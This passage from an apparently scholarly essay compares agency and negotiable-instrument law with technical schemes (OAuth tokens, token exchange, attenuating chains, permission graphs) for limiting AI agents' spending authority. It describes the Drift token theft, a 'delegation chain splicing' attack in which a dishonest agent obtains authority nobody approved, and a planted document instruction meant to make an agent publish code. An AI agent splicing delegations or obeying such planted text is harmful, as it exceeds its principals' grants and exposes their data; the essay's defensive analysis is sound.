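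Their approach could prevent many over-limit orders, but somebody still has to bear the losses from those that get through. It also would not stop C from passing on a false limit it received from B.

Another view, taken in the Restatement's commentary, is that software is simply a tool of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody expected. Deborah DeMott, the scholar who led work on the Restatement, compared such programs in 2006 to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Kolt replies that the comparison is out of date, because AI agents can now deceive people and withhold information. But users can be responsible for a tool even if it is complex or unpredictable. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected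 this argument in 2024.

Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or a tool affects orders over its spending limit. Suppose the company's own AI agent A, which may spend $10,000, orders $12,000 of paper from a seller who doesn't know about the limit. If A were a legal agent, the company could argue that A had no authority for the order, and the seller would have to show apparent authority. If A is a tool, the order is the company's own, as if an employee had typed the wrong number. The company would then have to rely on the law of mistake, which rarely helps unless the seller had reason to notice the error.

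### Contracts that software makes

American statutes mostly follow the tool approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its drafters described such programs as tools. They added that courts might read the definition more broadly if artificial intelligence enabled software to act autonomously.

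Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms. The company therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that nobody there had reviewed it. A program can also form a contract with a person who clicks a button knowing it will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

UETA gives more protection to people who make errors than to companies whose software does. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program may be able to cancel the transaction if the program offered no chance to correct the error, provided the person reports it promptly and has not benefited from the goods. A company whose own program made the error generally has to rely on the law of mistake.

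Section 14 does not settle who is bound by a contract when several firms are involved. Another section attributes an electronic act to a person if it was that person's act, which a court decides from the circumstances. In the $1,500 purchase, C is most naturally treated as the tool of the firm that runs it, so that firm placed the order. Whether the order binds the company depends on whether the firm had authority to act for it. Without that authority, the seller's best claim is against the firm, provided the seller can identify it.

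## Copied tokens, exclusive control and cancellation

In the purchase through A, B and C, the question under agency law is whether the firm that runs C had authority to buy for the company. A thief who has copied C's token has no authority, yet the seller may receive the same data from the thief as from C. The thief's chances of success depend on the type of token, much as the chances of someone who steals a paper document depend on whether it is payable to bearer or to a named person.

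### Two requests

Many online services use OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access to an account without revealing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the rules for bearer tokens. When C uses a bearer token to order from the seller's website, C's message contains the order and an extra line such as "Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM", where the last string is the token.

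The seller's service checks that the token is genuine, either by verifying its signature or by looking it up with the server that issued it. It also checks that the token is still valid and covers this kind of request. A well-designed token names the service it is meant for, so a dishonest service can't collect tokens from its customers and use them elsewhere.

None of these checks concerns who sent the message, so a thief who gets the token can do whatever C could do until it expires or someone cancels it. The standard requires encryption between C and the service, so the thief will usually have to find a copy elsewhere. Jones and Hardt mention two likely places: logs that record web addresses containing tokens, and the part of a company's own network that messages cross after the encrypted connection ends.

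A key-bound token requires more from the sender. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the usual method. C first shows the issuing server that it holds a secret key, and the server links the token to the matching public key. With every request, C then sends the token together with a newly signed proof. The proof contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that:

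1. the signature on the proof is valid;
2. the key that made it is the one linked to the token;
3. the address, type of request and token match those in the proof;
4. C made the proof recently, preferably within seconds or minutes.

A thief who copies this message gets the token and one proof, but cannot make another proof without C's secret key. The thief can resend the copied proof to the same address while it is still fresh, unless the service records each proof's unique number and refuses repeats. Fett and colleagues accept that keeping these records is sometimes impractical, for instance when several machines answer at one address and don't share records.

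The proof also leaves out the body of the message, where an order normally states the quantity and delivery address. Someone who altered the message in those few minutes might redirect the goods. The standard relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this, though developers can add more of the message to what C signs. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, a related standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, links the token to the certificate that C uses to set up the encrypted connection. This protects the whole message more tightly.

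### Bearer paper and "account payee" cheques

A bearer token works like a banknote or a cheque endorsed in blank, because anyone who holds it can use it. A key-bound token is more like a cheque payable to a named person, since a thief also needs that person's signature. A digital signature is much harder to forge than a handwritten one.

Most paper payable to a named person can be transferred by endorsement, but C cannot sign a key-bound token over to another AI agent. That agent would need a new token linked to its own key. In this way, the token is like an English cheque crossed "account payee", which no signature can transfer.

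The protection has gaps. Malicious software running inside C can use C's key to sign new proofs, even if the key never leaves the machine. Fett and colleagues also describe a bank employee who prepares proofs with future dates on a work computer and uses them later on another machine, out of sight of the bank's auditors. A service can block proofs prepared in advance by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

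A service that has never been set up for key-bound tokens will probably ignore the part of the token that names the key and accept the rest as a bearer token. This is like a bank clerk cashing a cheque without reading the words "account payee".

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens on a large scale from Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software firm Salesloft. Drift stored these tokens for its customers' accounts so that it could exchange data with other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

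From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to download data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, though the number that lost data could be lower. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler confirmed that they had lost data.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This shut out the attackers but also disconnected customers, who had to authorise new connections. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and cancelled those tokens.

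The attackers had searched the downloaded records for passwords and cloud keys, some of which people had typed into support requests. Cancelling the tokens did not disable these, so each had to be replaced separately. Cloudflare alone found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

Short lifetimes would have given limited protection. Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less, but many services also issue a refresh token, which software uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, and the stolen Drift tokens included refresh tokens. Key binding would have helped only if Drift had kept the secret keys somewhere the attackers could not use them.

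Drift's customers also had little to alert them to the theft, because they still had their tokens and the tokens still worked. When a robber took Finney's banknote from the mail, by contrast, the note failed to arrive.

### The same $1,500 twice

A cheque has only one original, so if C endorses a $1,500 cheque and hands it to another AI agent's operator, C's firm can no longer spend it. But if C sends a bearer token worth $1,500 to AI agent D, C keeps a copy. Both agents can then present the token, and together they can spend $3,000 without forging anything.

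Key binding stops D from using C's token, but C can still use it twice. An operator can also run two copies of C at once with the same key.

Cheques now have a version of this problem, because a customer can deposit one by photographing it and then cash the paper original elsewhere. A Federal Reserve rule in force since 2018 assigns the loss but leaves both versions in existence. The bank that accepted the photograph generally has to compensate a bank that took the original and lost money as a result, unless the original carried a restriction such as "for mobile deposit only".

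### Control instead of possession

Trade lawyers faced the same difficulty when they tried to replace paper bills of lading with computer files. The buyer of a bill needs to know that nobody else holds a bill for the same cargo. The lawyers solved this by requiring exclusive control of the file, rather than requiring the file itself to be unique.

The 2017 UN Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records treats a person as possessing an electronic record if a reliable method gives that person exclusive control of it and identifies them. Transferring control then has the same effect as handing over a paper document.

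Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 requires the system to make the document distinguishable from any copies and protect it against unauthorised changes. Only one person, or several acting jointly, may be able to control the document at a time, and whoever has control must be able to prove that they have it. A transfer must take control away from the previous holder. Reading the document does not count as controlling it, so a merchant can email copies of an electronic bill to an insurer or a customs broker without creating a second bill.

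In practice, a company or a shared database keeps a register of who controls each document. The carrier delivers to whoever the register lists as in control, so a thief gains nothing by copying the file. The much greater danger is that a thief takes over the merchant's account on the register.

### Who takes free under Article 12

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, part of the 2022 amendments, extends this approach to "controllable electronic records", which include many kinds of digital token. To have control of a record, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all of its benefit. They must also have the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer control. Finally, they must be able to identify themselves as the person with these powers, though they can use an account number or cryptographic key instead of a name.

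The article protects a "qualifying purchaser", someone who gets control of the record for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim. That purchaser takes the record free of such claims. As with notes, a public filing does not by itself count as notice.

Suppose an electronic record represents an invoice, and the customer has agreed to pay whoever controls the record. A hacker takes control of the record and sells it to an honest finance company. The finance company can keep both the record and the right to be paid, even though the hacker had no right to either. The record resembles bearer paper in this respect, because the hacker does not have to forge anyone's endorsement to sell it.

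The protection is narrower than a good-faith holder's. It defeats other people's claims to own the invoice but not, by itself, the customer's complaints about the goods. A bakery that owed money on such an invoice for a faulty oven could still hold back the repair cost, unless it had agreed not to raise defences against later buyers of the invoice.

The protection also covers only the record and certain rights to payment linked to it. If a record lists its controller as the owner of a car, an honest buyer of the record does not take the car free of other people's claims. By the same reasoning, Article 12 would give little protection to someone who acquired a record of C's authority to spend $1,500, because that authority is not a debt anyone already owes.

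A bearer token would usually fail the test for control because its holder cannot stop someone with a copy from using it. The purposes also differ, since a seller is meant to give up an electronic trade document completely, whereas A normally wants to keep its own authority and supervise B after passing some of it on. Engineers working on AI agents have therefore concentrated on making each payment unique and have mostly let the record of authority circulate freely.

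### Credentials that work once

The simplest way to stop someone from using a credential twice is for the service to record each one it accepts. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that AP2, the Google-led payment standard, did not require this, so a valid mandate could go through several times before it expired. This can happen without a thief, because software commonly repeats a request when it gets no answer.

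Lan and colleagues at eBay propose a checkpoint between AI agents and payment services. Each mandate carries a unique number, which the checkpoint accepts only once, so that a thief can't send a used mandate to the same shop again. The checkpoint also compares a signed hash of the task, AI agent, merchant and permitted action with the request it has received, so that a thief can't redirect an unused mandate to a different shop.

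In simulations, the checkpoint blocked every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. As expected, a comparison system without either check blocked none. The speed is the useful result because it suggests that the delay from checking is not a good reason to accept repeats. However, the checkpoint marks the number as used before it forwards the payment, so if the payment service then fails, an honest buyer may need a new mandate.

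*Provable Authority*, a design paper from ChainIT, which sells such systems, describes a single-use credential tied to one transaction. The credential lasts seconds or minutes and contains a hash of the payer, payee, amount, destination and other details. Before sending the money, the payment system recomputes the hash from the actual instruction. If someone has changed the supplier's bank account since the approval, the hashes differ and the system stops the payment. The credential is also bound to a key, so a copy is useless without that key. The paper reports no measurements, so how well the design works in practice is unknown.

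### Two AI agents and one $4,000 limit

Single-use credentials do not prevent overspending by themselves, because two credentials can draw on the same money. If B lets both C and D draw on its $4,000 instead of giving each a fixed share, they could each place a $2,500 order at the same moment and overspend by $1,000.

If the system only checks the balance, it reads $4,000 when C's request arrives and approves the order. D's request arrives before the system has recorded C's order, so the system reads $4,000 again and approves D's order. The two have now spent $5,000, although each order was within the limit when the system checked it.

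*Provable Authority* avoids this with its reservations, because its ledger handles competing requests one at a time. If C's request comes first, the ledger reserves $2,500 and leaves $1,500, so it refuses D's order. If C's purchase falls through, the $2,500 becomes available again.

B could instead give each AI agent $2,000 in advance. Nobody would then have to consult a shared ledger, but neither agent could place a $2,500 order even if the whole $4,000 were unspent.

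Reserving money creates a problem when a payment request gets no answer. C's $2,500 may or may not have gone out. If the ledger releases the money and D spends it, and C's payment turns out to have succeeded, the total is $5,000 again. *Provable Authority* treats the result as unknown until the system has checked with the payment network, and forbids retrying the payment before then. D may therefore have to wait for money that C never spent.

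The method works only if every payment goes through the same ledger, so it does not help sellers who check only C's mandate. Zhou and Zhang similarly note that the shared-budget guarantees of another system, Bounded Agents, assume that it decides on requests one at a time.

### Cancelling authority that arrived by two routes

A company that cancels a cheque usually has to deal with only one document and one bank. When it cancels a grant of authority to an AI agent, it also has to consider everyone further down the chain. Suppose agent A passed authority to B, and B passed it to C. If the company withdraws A's authority, B's should normally end too, since B got it from A. But C may also have received authority from another source.

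Suppose the company has a second AI agent, M, which orders supplies for repairs and has also authorised C. C passes some of its work to E. One chain of grants now runs from the company through A, B and C to E, and another runs from the company through M and C to E.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an AI agent should keep its authority as long as at least one valid route still leads back to the principal. To find who loses authority, the system lists everyone it can reach from the principal before the cancellation, then everyone it can still reach afterwards. The difference is the set to cut off. With G for all the grants and *e* for the cancelled one:

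lost authority = reach(G) − reach(G without *e*)

In the example, the company can at first reach A, B, C, E and M. After it cancels its grant to A, it can still reach M, C and E, so only A and B lose their authority. A system that cancelled everything below A would wrongly cut off C and E and stop the repair orders.

A cancellation can also reach too few agents when authority passes between companies. If A authorises C, and C authorises an AI agent at another firm, a cancellation that covers only the first firm's records leaves the other firm's agent active. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 cancellations and found that a system limited in this way missed at least one party in all 880 cases where the cancellation should have crossed a boundary.

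A subtler error occurs when the company cancels two grants together. If it cancels C's grants from both B and M, C should lose all its authority. But a program that checks each cancellation separately finds C's other route intact both times, and cuts off nobody. In tests on randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed someone who should have been cut off in about 21 percent of the combinations tried. The program should instead remove all the cancelled grants first and then work out who is still reachable.

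It is uncertain how often shared AI agents occur in real businesses. Liu and colleagues found them in 13 of their 25 test set-ups, but they had designed those workflows themselves. They also reviewed public applications and found many steps with more than one predecessor, which shows how work flows but not necessarily who granted authority to whom.

The rule also gives only a yes-or-no result. If B had given C $1,500 and M had given it $300, C should keep just $300 after B's grant ends, so a payment system would have to track the amount that came by each route. If a thief has C's secret key, the company should cancel C altogether, however many routes remain. Liu and colleagues accept that outright cancellation is suitable in that case.

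### Until everyone knows

VERA determines who should lose authority but does not specify how they find out. Until they do, a seller may accept an order under a grant that no longer exists.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would make this gap very short. A central server keeps the real credentials and uses them on behalf of AI agents, which receive only restricted, key-bound tokens. When a user cancels a token, the server must stop accepting it within one second and any tokens derived from it within five seconds. Tokens would normally last 15 minutes, and never more than an hour.

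These are requirements in a draft, and nobody has yet shown that large systems can meet them. They are plausible because every request goes through the server, which can refuse it. But all the firms in a chain must then trust and use the same server, which also holds many customers' credentials in one place, as Drift did. Sweeney's design protects those credentials from a hijacked AI agent, but not from a break-in at the server.

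A status list lets sellers check for cancelled credentials without contacting a central server for each request. The issuer regularly publishes a signed list of credentials it has cancelled, and sellers save a copy. *Provable Authority* would let a seller rely on an older copy for a small payment to a familiar supplier, but require a live check for a large, unusual or irreversible one. If the permitted age is 15 minutes and the seller saved its list at noon, a cancellation at 12:01 may go unnoticed until 12:15. The paper counts this as a remaining risk.

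Liu and colleagues estimate how many actions an AI agent could take after its authority is cancelled by adding the time services rely on saved information to the time the news takes to arrive, then multiplying the total by the agent's rate of activity. If an agent places two orders a minute, services rely on a saved list for 15 minutes, and the news takes one minute to arrive, the agent could place 32 orders after its authority ended. At $40 each, they would cost $1,280. Some actions may also be under way already. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent further down the chain can continue working after the one above it has changed its plan.

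Paper documents had the same gap, often lasting days, and the law decided who bore any loss during it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a customer can order a bank to stop a cheque, but the order counts only if it arrives early enough to give the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. If the bank pays before it has had that opportunity, the customer bears the loss. Even a timely order binds only the bank, so a good-faith holder of the cheque can still sue the customer who wrote it.

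Other rules on cancellation also protect people who have not yet learned of a change, though they differ on who bears the loss instead. The law can protect a dismissed purchasing manager's old supplier, or someone who accepts a power of attorney that has ended, as long as they do not know of the dismissal or termination. Article 12 protects a customer who pays the former controller of an electronic invoice before receiving proper notice that control has changed. The new controller must then recover the money from the former one.

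None of these technical proposals settles who pays for an order placed in the gap. By analogy with the paper rules, the company would pay if it cancelled C's authority at 12:01 and the seller, relying on its noon list, shipped $1,500 of goods at 12:10. If the seller was still using the noon list at 12:30, the loss would more naturally fall on the seller, who could have downloaded a new one.

That second result would depart from the law of notes, which does not generally expect buyers to search registers. That rule made sense when searching meant writing a letter or travelling to a public office. It is harder to defend when a computer can check a list before every sale, provided the seller knows which list to check and the issuer keeps it running.

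## How a chain of delegation is checked

A seller with an up-to-date list of cancelled credentials still has to find out whether C's authority ever came from the company. A valid signature on C's token identifies only the token's issuer. There are three grants between the company and C, and the seller needs evidence of each one. The existing standard for exchanging tokens along a chain provides little of that evidence.

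### What the token-exchange standard records

In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, approved an extension of OAuth called token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a server that takes in existing tokens and issues a new one. Suppose B wants C to place an order for the company. B sends the server a subject token, which identifies the company, and an actor token, which identifies C. If both are valid and the server's policy allows the exchange, the server issues a token for C to use.

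If the new token uses what the standard calls impersonation, its recipients cannot tell C from the company. If it uses delegation, the token names the company as the subject and records C as the current actor in a field called "act". The server can nest one "act" field inside another to record earlier actors, so C's entry can contain B's, and B's can contain A's.

Jones and colleagues say that a service deciding whether to accept the token must consider only its main contents and the current actor. The earlier actors in this list are "informational only", so a seller who refused every order that had passed through A would be breaking the standard.

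The list also records only identities and has no place for A's $10,000 limit or B's $4,000 limit. The server may give C's token a lower limit than B's, but the seller can't confirm this from the token and has to trust the server. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so if the company cancels B's token, C's keeps working unless the server's operator has arranged otherwise.

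### Genuine tokens, false history

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a report sent to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, describes a weakness in this process. The standard requires the server to check that the subject token and the actor token are each genuine, but not that they belong to the same job. A dishonest AI agent that works for several clients could therefore pair one client's token with the credentials of an AI agent from another client's chain. The server would then sign a token for a combination that nobody had approved.

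In one of the report's examples, a hospital has an AI agent that handles an oncologist's clinical notes and passes work to a second agent that fetches lab results. A third agent writes reports for the radiology department. An attacker who took over the notes agent could use it to obtain a token that contained only real identities and showed the radiology agent acting for the oncologist. The radiology agent might then be able to open chemotherapy records.

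Chiradeep, who reported the splicing problem, inferred it from the wording of the standard and described no splicing attack on a working system. Chiradeep cited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID as a precedent. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that the flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to, and Chiradeep (2026) accepted that the connection was weaker than first presented.

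They also disagreed about what the standard should do. It already tells services not to base access decisions on earlier actors, so one could blame developers who ignore that instruction. But according to the report, people will use the list anyway, for instance to decide who was responsible for a mistake or whether a human approved an action. Lombardo thought each server should decide which exchanges are too risky, because nobody can predict which other agents an AI agent will need. Chiradeep replied that operators can't weigh a risk nobody has told them about, and he knew of no mainstream server that checks whether a chain is real. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a related draft, agreed that the standard has a gap.

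Splicing has a similar effect to a forged endorsement, although the report does not compare it with paper fraud. In both cases a series of transfers looks complete and ends with someone who should have received nothing. But every signature behind a spliced chain is genuine, whereas the thief who stole the carpenter's cheque had to forge one. Splicing is closer to what Camacho did in Virginia when he attached a real notarised signature page to a different power of attorney.

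In one sense the delegation did happen, since the dishonest AI agent handed the client's authority to an outsider. But the client did not consent, and the client's consent also matters in agency law when one legal agent appoints another.

Under one proposed fix, each token names the AI agent that may act next, and the server refuses anyone else. This resembles the Geneva rule that a buyer must check for an unbroken series of endorsements. But a dishonest AI agent could ask the server for a token that names an outsider, so Chiradeep argues that the server must also check whether that hand-off is allowed. Dissanayaka's group is considering a consent step at each hand-off, because AI agents often find their helpers only after a job has started. Every hand-off would then have to wait for the server, and if the server failed, no AI agent could pass work to another.

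### Checking every link

Other proposals put the evidence in the chain itself, so that a seller can check it without contacting a server. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) and *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describe very similar methods. Each grant contains the public key of the AI agent that receives it. That AI agent can sign a further grant to another AI agent, and the last AI agent in the chain presents all the grants to the seller. The seller needs to know only the company's public key in advance.

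The seller's software then makes these checks, and refuses the order if any of them fails:

1. Every grant has a valid signature. The company's key must have signed the first grant, and the key named in each grant must have signed the next.
2. Every grant after the first contains the hash of the grant before it, called its parent.
3. The scope of each grant lies within its parent's scope.
4. No grant has expired, and none lasts longer than its parent.
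5. The chain has no more links than the company allowed.
6. Whoever presents the chain can prove possession of the secret key that matches the last grant.

The software then compares the order with the last grant.

Niyikiza explicitly states the second half of the first check, the rule about who must sign the next grant. Asor also requires a valid signature on every grant, but the listed steps specify whose key to use only for the first one. A developer should include this rule because anyone who has seen A's grant to B can compute its hash. Without the rule, a stranger could write a grant that passes B's authority to the stranger.

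The hash prevents a subtler kind of substitution. Suppose A gives B two grants of $4,000, one for office supplies and one for repairs, and B passes $1,500 of the office-supplies money to C. A then cancels the office-supplies grant. Without the hash, C could present its own grant together with the repairs grant. B's signature would be valid and $1,500 would be within the limit, so the check would pass even though the grant C's money came from had been cancelled. With the hash, the check fails because the hash in C's grant matches only the office-supplies grant.

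Scope can cover much more than money. B may lower a maximum, remove permitted suppliers or add forbidden goods, but may not do the reverse. B can't escape a limit by leaving it out, because both designs treat a missing limit as wider authority. If the seller's software finds a kind of limit it does not recognise, it must refuse the order.

Under Niyikiza's rules, once the company limits any field of an order, it has to list every field an order may contain. If it lists the amount and the supplier but forgets the delivery address, no order with a delivery address will pass. The rule stops an AI agent from adding a field the company never considered, but a small oversight can also block legitimate orders.

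### The $1,500 order and the $6,000 grant

Suppose the company allows two further hand-offs after its own grant to A, and the grants look like this:

| Signed by | Given to | Limit per order | Expires |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Company | A | $10,000 | 6 p.m. |
| A | B | $4,000 | 3 p.m. |
| B | C | $1,500 | 1 p.m. |

At noon, C sends all three grants to the seller with an order for $1,500 of paper. The seller's software verifies the first signature with the company's public key. It then verifies the second with A's public key, which is in the first grant, and the third with B's, which is in the second. Both hashes match. The limits fall from $10,000 to $4,000 to $1,500, each later grant expires before the one before it, and there are two further hand-offs, as the company allowed.

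C also signs a new proof with its secret key. In Niyikiza's design this proof includes the details of the order, so nobody can change the amount or the supplier without invalidating the signature. The usual proof for a key-bound token omits these details. The order is within C's limit, so the seller's software accepts it.

Suppose B writes $6,000 into C's grant instead of $1,500. B signed the grant, so the signature is valid, and the hash, expiry time and number of links are also correct. The chain fails only the third check, because $6,000 is more than the $4,000 B was granted. The chain would have passed if the software had compared C's grant only with the company's original $10,000, which is why each grant has to be within the one just before it.

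The chain fails even if C orders only $1,500 of paper, because the software rejects the grant before it considers the order. B could have avoided this by using software that follows Asor's rule for making grants, which takes the smaller of what B has and what B asks to pass on:

C's limit = min($4,000, $6,000) = $4,000

C can't easily cheat either. If it changes $1,500 to $6,000 in a genuine grant, B's signature no longer matches. If it leaves out the grant from B and presents only the first two to use B's $4,000, it can't prove that it holds B's secret key.

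These checks apply to one order at a time. Seven orders of $1,500 would each pass, even though they total $10,500, more than the company gave A. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens do not limit how often an AI agent uses them. A limit on total spending still needs a shared ledger, such as the one in *Provable Authority*.

### Macaroons and earlier systems

The idea of passing on a narrower permission is much older than AI agents. In 1966, Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that allow particular operations. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, applied the idea to web services.

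A macaroon uses a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a particular secret. The issuer starts with its own secret and computes a tag. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition and use the current tag as the key for the next one:

tag 0 = H(issuer's secret, macaroon's name)

tag 1 = H(tag 0, "amount up to $4,000")

tag 2 = H(tag 1, "amount up to $1,500")

The holder passes on the conditions and only the newest tag. C, who receives tag 2, can add conditions but can't remove the $1,500 limit, because nobody can compute tag 1 from tag 2. Adding the condition "amount up to $6,000" would have no effect, because an order has to meet every condition.

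A service needs the issuer's secret to check a macaroon, and anyone with that secret can also create new macaroons. This can work when one company runs all the services, but the company in the example would have to give every seller the secret, which would let them create macaroons in its name. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this by using public keys, but it expresses conditions in a logic language that every checker must be able to run. Niyikiza and Asor use a fixed set of limit types that software can compare more simply.

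In January 2025, Tobin South and colleagues made an early case for signed delegation to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They proposed adding a delegation token to the systems people already use to log in to websites, so a service could check which person an agent acted for and within what limits. This would let companies keep their existing identity systems. They also thought it more practical to limit which resources an agent can reach than to list everything it may do.

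Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, agree about limiting resources, but object that such proposals mainly concern how to issue and check credentials and do not deal with chains of delegation between AI agents. The newer drafts partly answer this objection by checking every link, but Ibrahim and Li would rather use tokens to feed facts about delegations into a central record that can change as the work goes on.

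### What each design needs, reveals and costs

The designs differ mainly in whether a seller has to contact a server and how much the seller learns about the rest of the chain.

**Attenuating tokens** need a server only to issue the first grant. After that, A can authorise B and B can authorise C without contacting anyone, and the seller can check the chain offline. Payments are a partial exception, because Niyikiza requires services to record each proof they accept for an irreversible action so that nobody can use it twice. Services that accept the same chain may have to share those records. Asor adds a saved list of cancelled grants, while Niyikiza leaves cancellation to other systems and relies on short token lifetimes.

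This independence reduces privacy because the seller receives every grant and can see that A may spend $10,000 per order and B $4,000. A seller negotiating with C could use that information to hold out for a higher price. Niyikiza warns that a chain can reveal who works with whom and on what, and recommends showing it only to those who need to check it.

The chains are also fairly large. Niyikiza puts a typical token at 1 to 4 kilobytes, so the three grants in the example would take 3 to 12 kilobytes. Many web servers reject a request if the part that normally holds the token is larger than 4 to 8 kilobytes, so developers would have to send the chain in the main body of the request.

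**Actor chains** let companies choose how much of the path to reveal. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers three levels of disclosure. The seller can see all of A, B and C, a subset the server chooses, or only C. Each level has two versions, making six in all. The seller either relies only on the server's account of the path or also receives evidence based on each AI agent's signature for its own step.

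All six need a server at each exchange, and the signed versions also require each AI agent to produce a proof. They establish the path an order took but don't define spending rules, so a perfectly recorded path could still include B's $6,000 grant unless the server checked the amounts separately. A company that shows the seller only C protects its suppliers' identities, but the seller then can't refuse orders that passed through a firm it distrusts.

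An AI agent joins the recorded chain only when it acts towards someone further along, not when it receives a token. Endorsement works in much the same way, since a person who keeps a cheque never signs the back. Prasad and colleagues also let a recipient sign an optional acknowledgement that it accepts responsibility for a particular step. This signature could be useful evidence in a payment dispute, but a court would still have to decide whether the firm behind the AI agent had promised to pay.

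**Delegation records** add more detail about each hand-off. The "act" field does little more than identify each actor, so *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta (2026), proposes that each hand-off also preserve what the user originally authorised and limit what the next AI agent may do. The delegating AI agent confirms the record, so C could not invent a grant from B. If B were dishonest, its confirmation would prove only that B had made the grant, so someone would still have to compare the amounts.

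The splicing report suggests a similar receipt, signed by the server, stating who delegated to whom, when and with what scope. Chiradeep sees receipts mainly as evidence for later audits, for example in hospitals and banks. Sellers could check the receipts without contacting the server again, but including them would make the tokens larger and the system more complicated. The receipts would also show the seller some of the company's arrangements, as the attenuating tokens do.

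**Permission graphs** do not ask the AI agent to carry the chain. In Ibrahim and Li's design, a central service keeps an up-to-date map of people, AI agents, resources and delegations, and other systems consult it before each action. For an AI agent to open a document, there must be a path of valid delegations to it from a person who may open that document. The AI agent must also be working in the right part of the organisation at the time:

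permitted agents = agents reached by delegation ∩ agents in the right scope

For example, suppose Alice authorises a planning agent, which authorises one AI agent to read documents and another to change code. If a document contains a planted instruction to publish the code, the reading agent may be fooled, but the service will refuse the action because nobody gave that agent access to the code. Ibrahim and Li prove that, if the model meets their conditions, every AI agent it admits has a delegation path back to a person with the necessary permission.

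Tests of the design used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, adding the AI agents and their delegations raised the median time for a check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean rose to 2.2 times its earlier level, so a minority of checks became much slower. Adding a new delegation took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds across the tests. These figures come from a single laptop-class machine, so they probably leave out most of the delay a seller would face when consulting another company's service over the internet.

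A permission graph can reveal very little to the seller, who may need only a yes or no, but its operator sees everything. A cancellation can take effect at the next check. But every check needs the service to be running, and Ibrahim and Li assume a service that all the AI agents can reach and trust. This is much easier to arrange inside a company than among the company, the firms that run B and C, and an unfamiliar seller. Ibrahim and Li's general model also lets developers define when one scope is narrower than another, so someone would have to add the rule that $6,000 does not fit within $4,000.

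Attenuating tokens seem the best fit for the purchase in the example, because the seller has no prior relationship with anyone in the chain. The seller would still need a trustworthy way to get the company's public key. A permission graph makes more sense inside one company, where a shared service already exists and managers want to cancel permissions quickly.

### Where the drafts stand

None of the new internet proposals for recording or limiting a chain is a standard yet. Anyone can submit an internet draft, and each version lapses after six months unless its authors replace it. The current versions from Niyikiza, Prasad and colleagues and Liu and colleagues date from June 2026 and expire in December. Asor's dates from September and expires in March 2027. The April version of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), which proposed a common format for the "act" field, expired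 on 1 November.

A separate draft on carrying identity and authority between organisations' systems has gone further. The OAuth group adopted it, and the IETF's steering group, the IESG, invited final comments by 11 May 2026 in its *Last Call* (2026). Asor still listed it as a draft in September. It helps a token cross between companies, but according to Asor it does not prove that each grant in a chain is narrower than the one before.

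Tenuo, the firm behind Niyikiza's draft, already has a working implementation of the checks. Its developers are testing mathematically whether the rules for comparing scopes could let authority grow. They have found no such case among combinations of up to eight limits and eight values, but this does not prove that larger combinations are safe.

The drafts also need to agree on details. Asor and Niyikiza use the same field name for the maximum depth of a chain but count the depth differently. If the company sets the field to 2, the chain through A, B and C passes Niyikiza's check and fails Asor's. Asor says the two designs are meant to converge. Until they do, a seller using one draft could refuse a valid order because it followed the other.

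### Attenuation and *nemo dat*

None of these drafts discusses negotiable documents, but attenuation enforces the same principle as *nemo dat*. B had only $4,000 to give, so its $6,000 grant fails.

The finance company that honestly bought the bakery's note, by contrast, could collect more than the oven seller could have. Checking a delegation chain can't produce that result, because the software checks the grants, the keys, the order and the time, but not whether the seller was honest, gave value or had reason to be suspicious. It would refuse both an honest seller and one who was secretly working with B.

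Attenuation itself therefore gives a good-faith seller no better claim against the company. A better claim would have to come from a separate rule, such as apparent authority or a contract.

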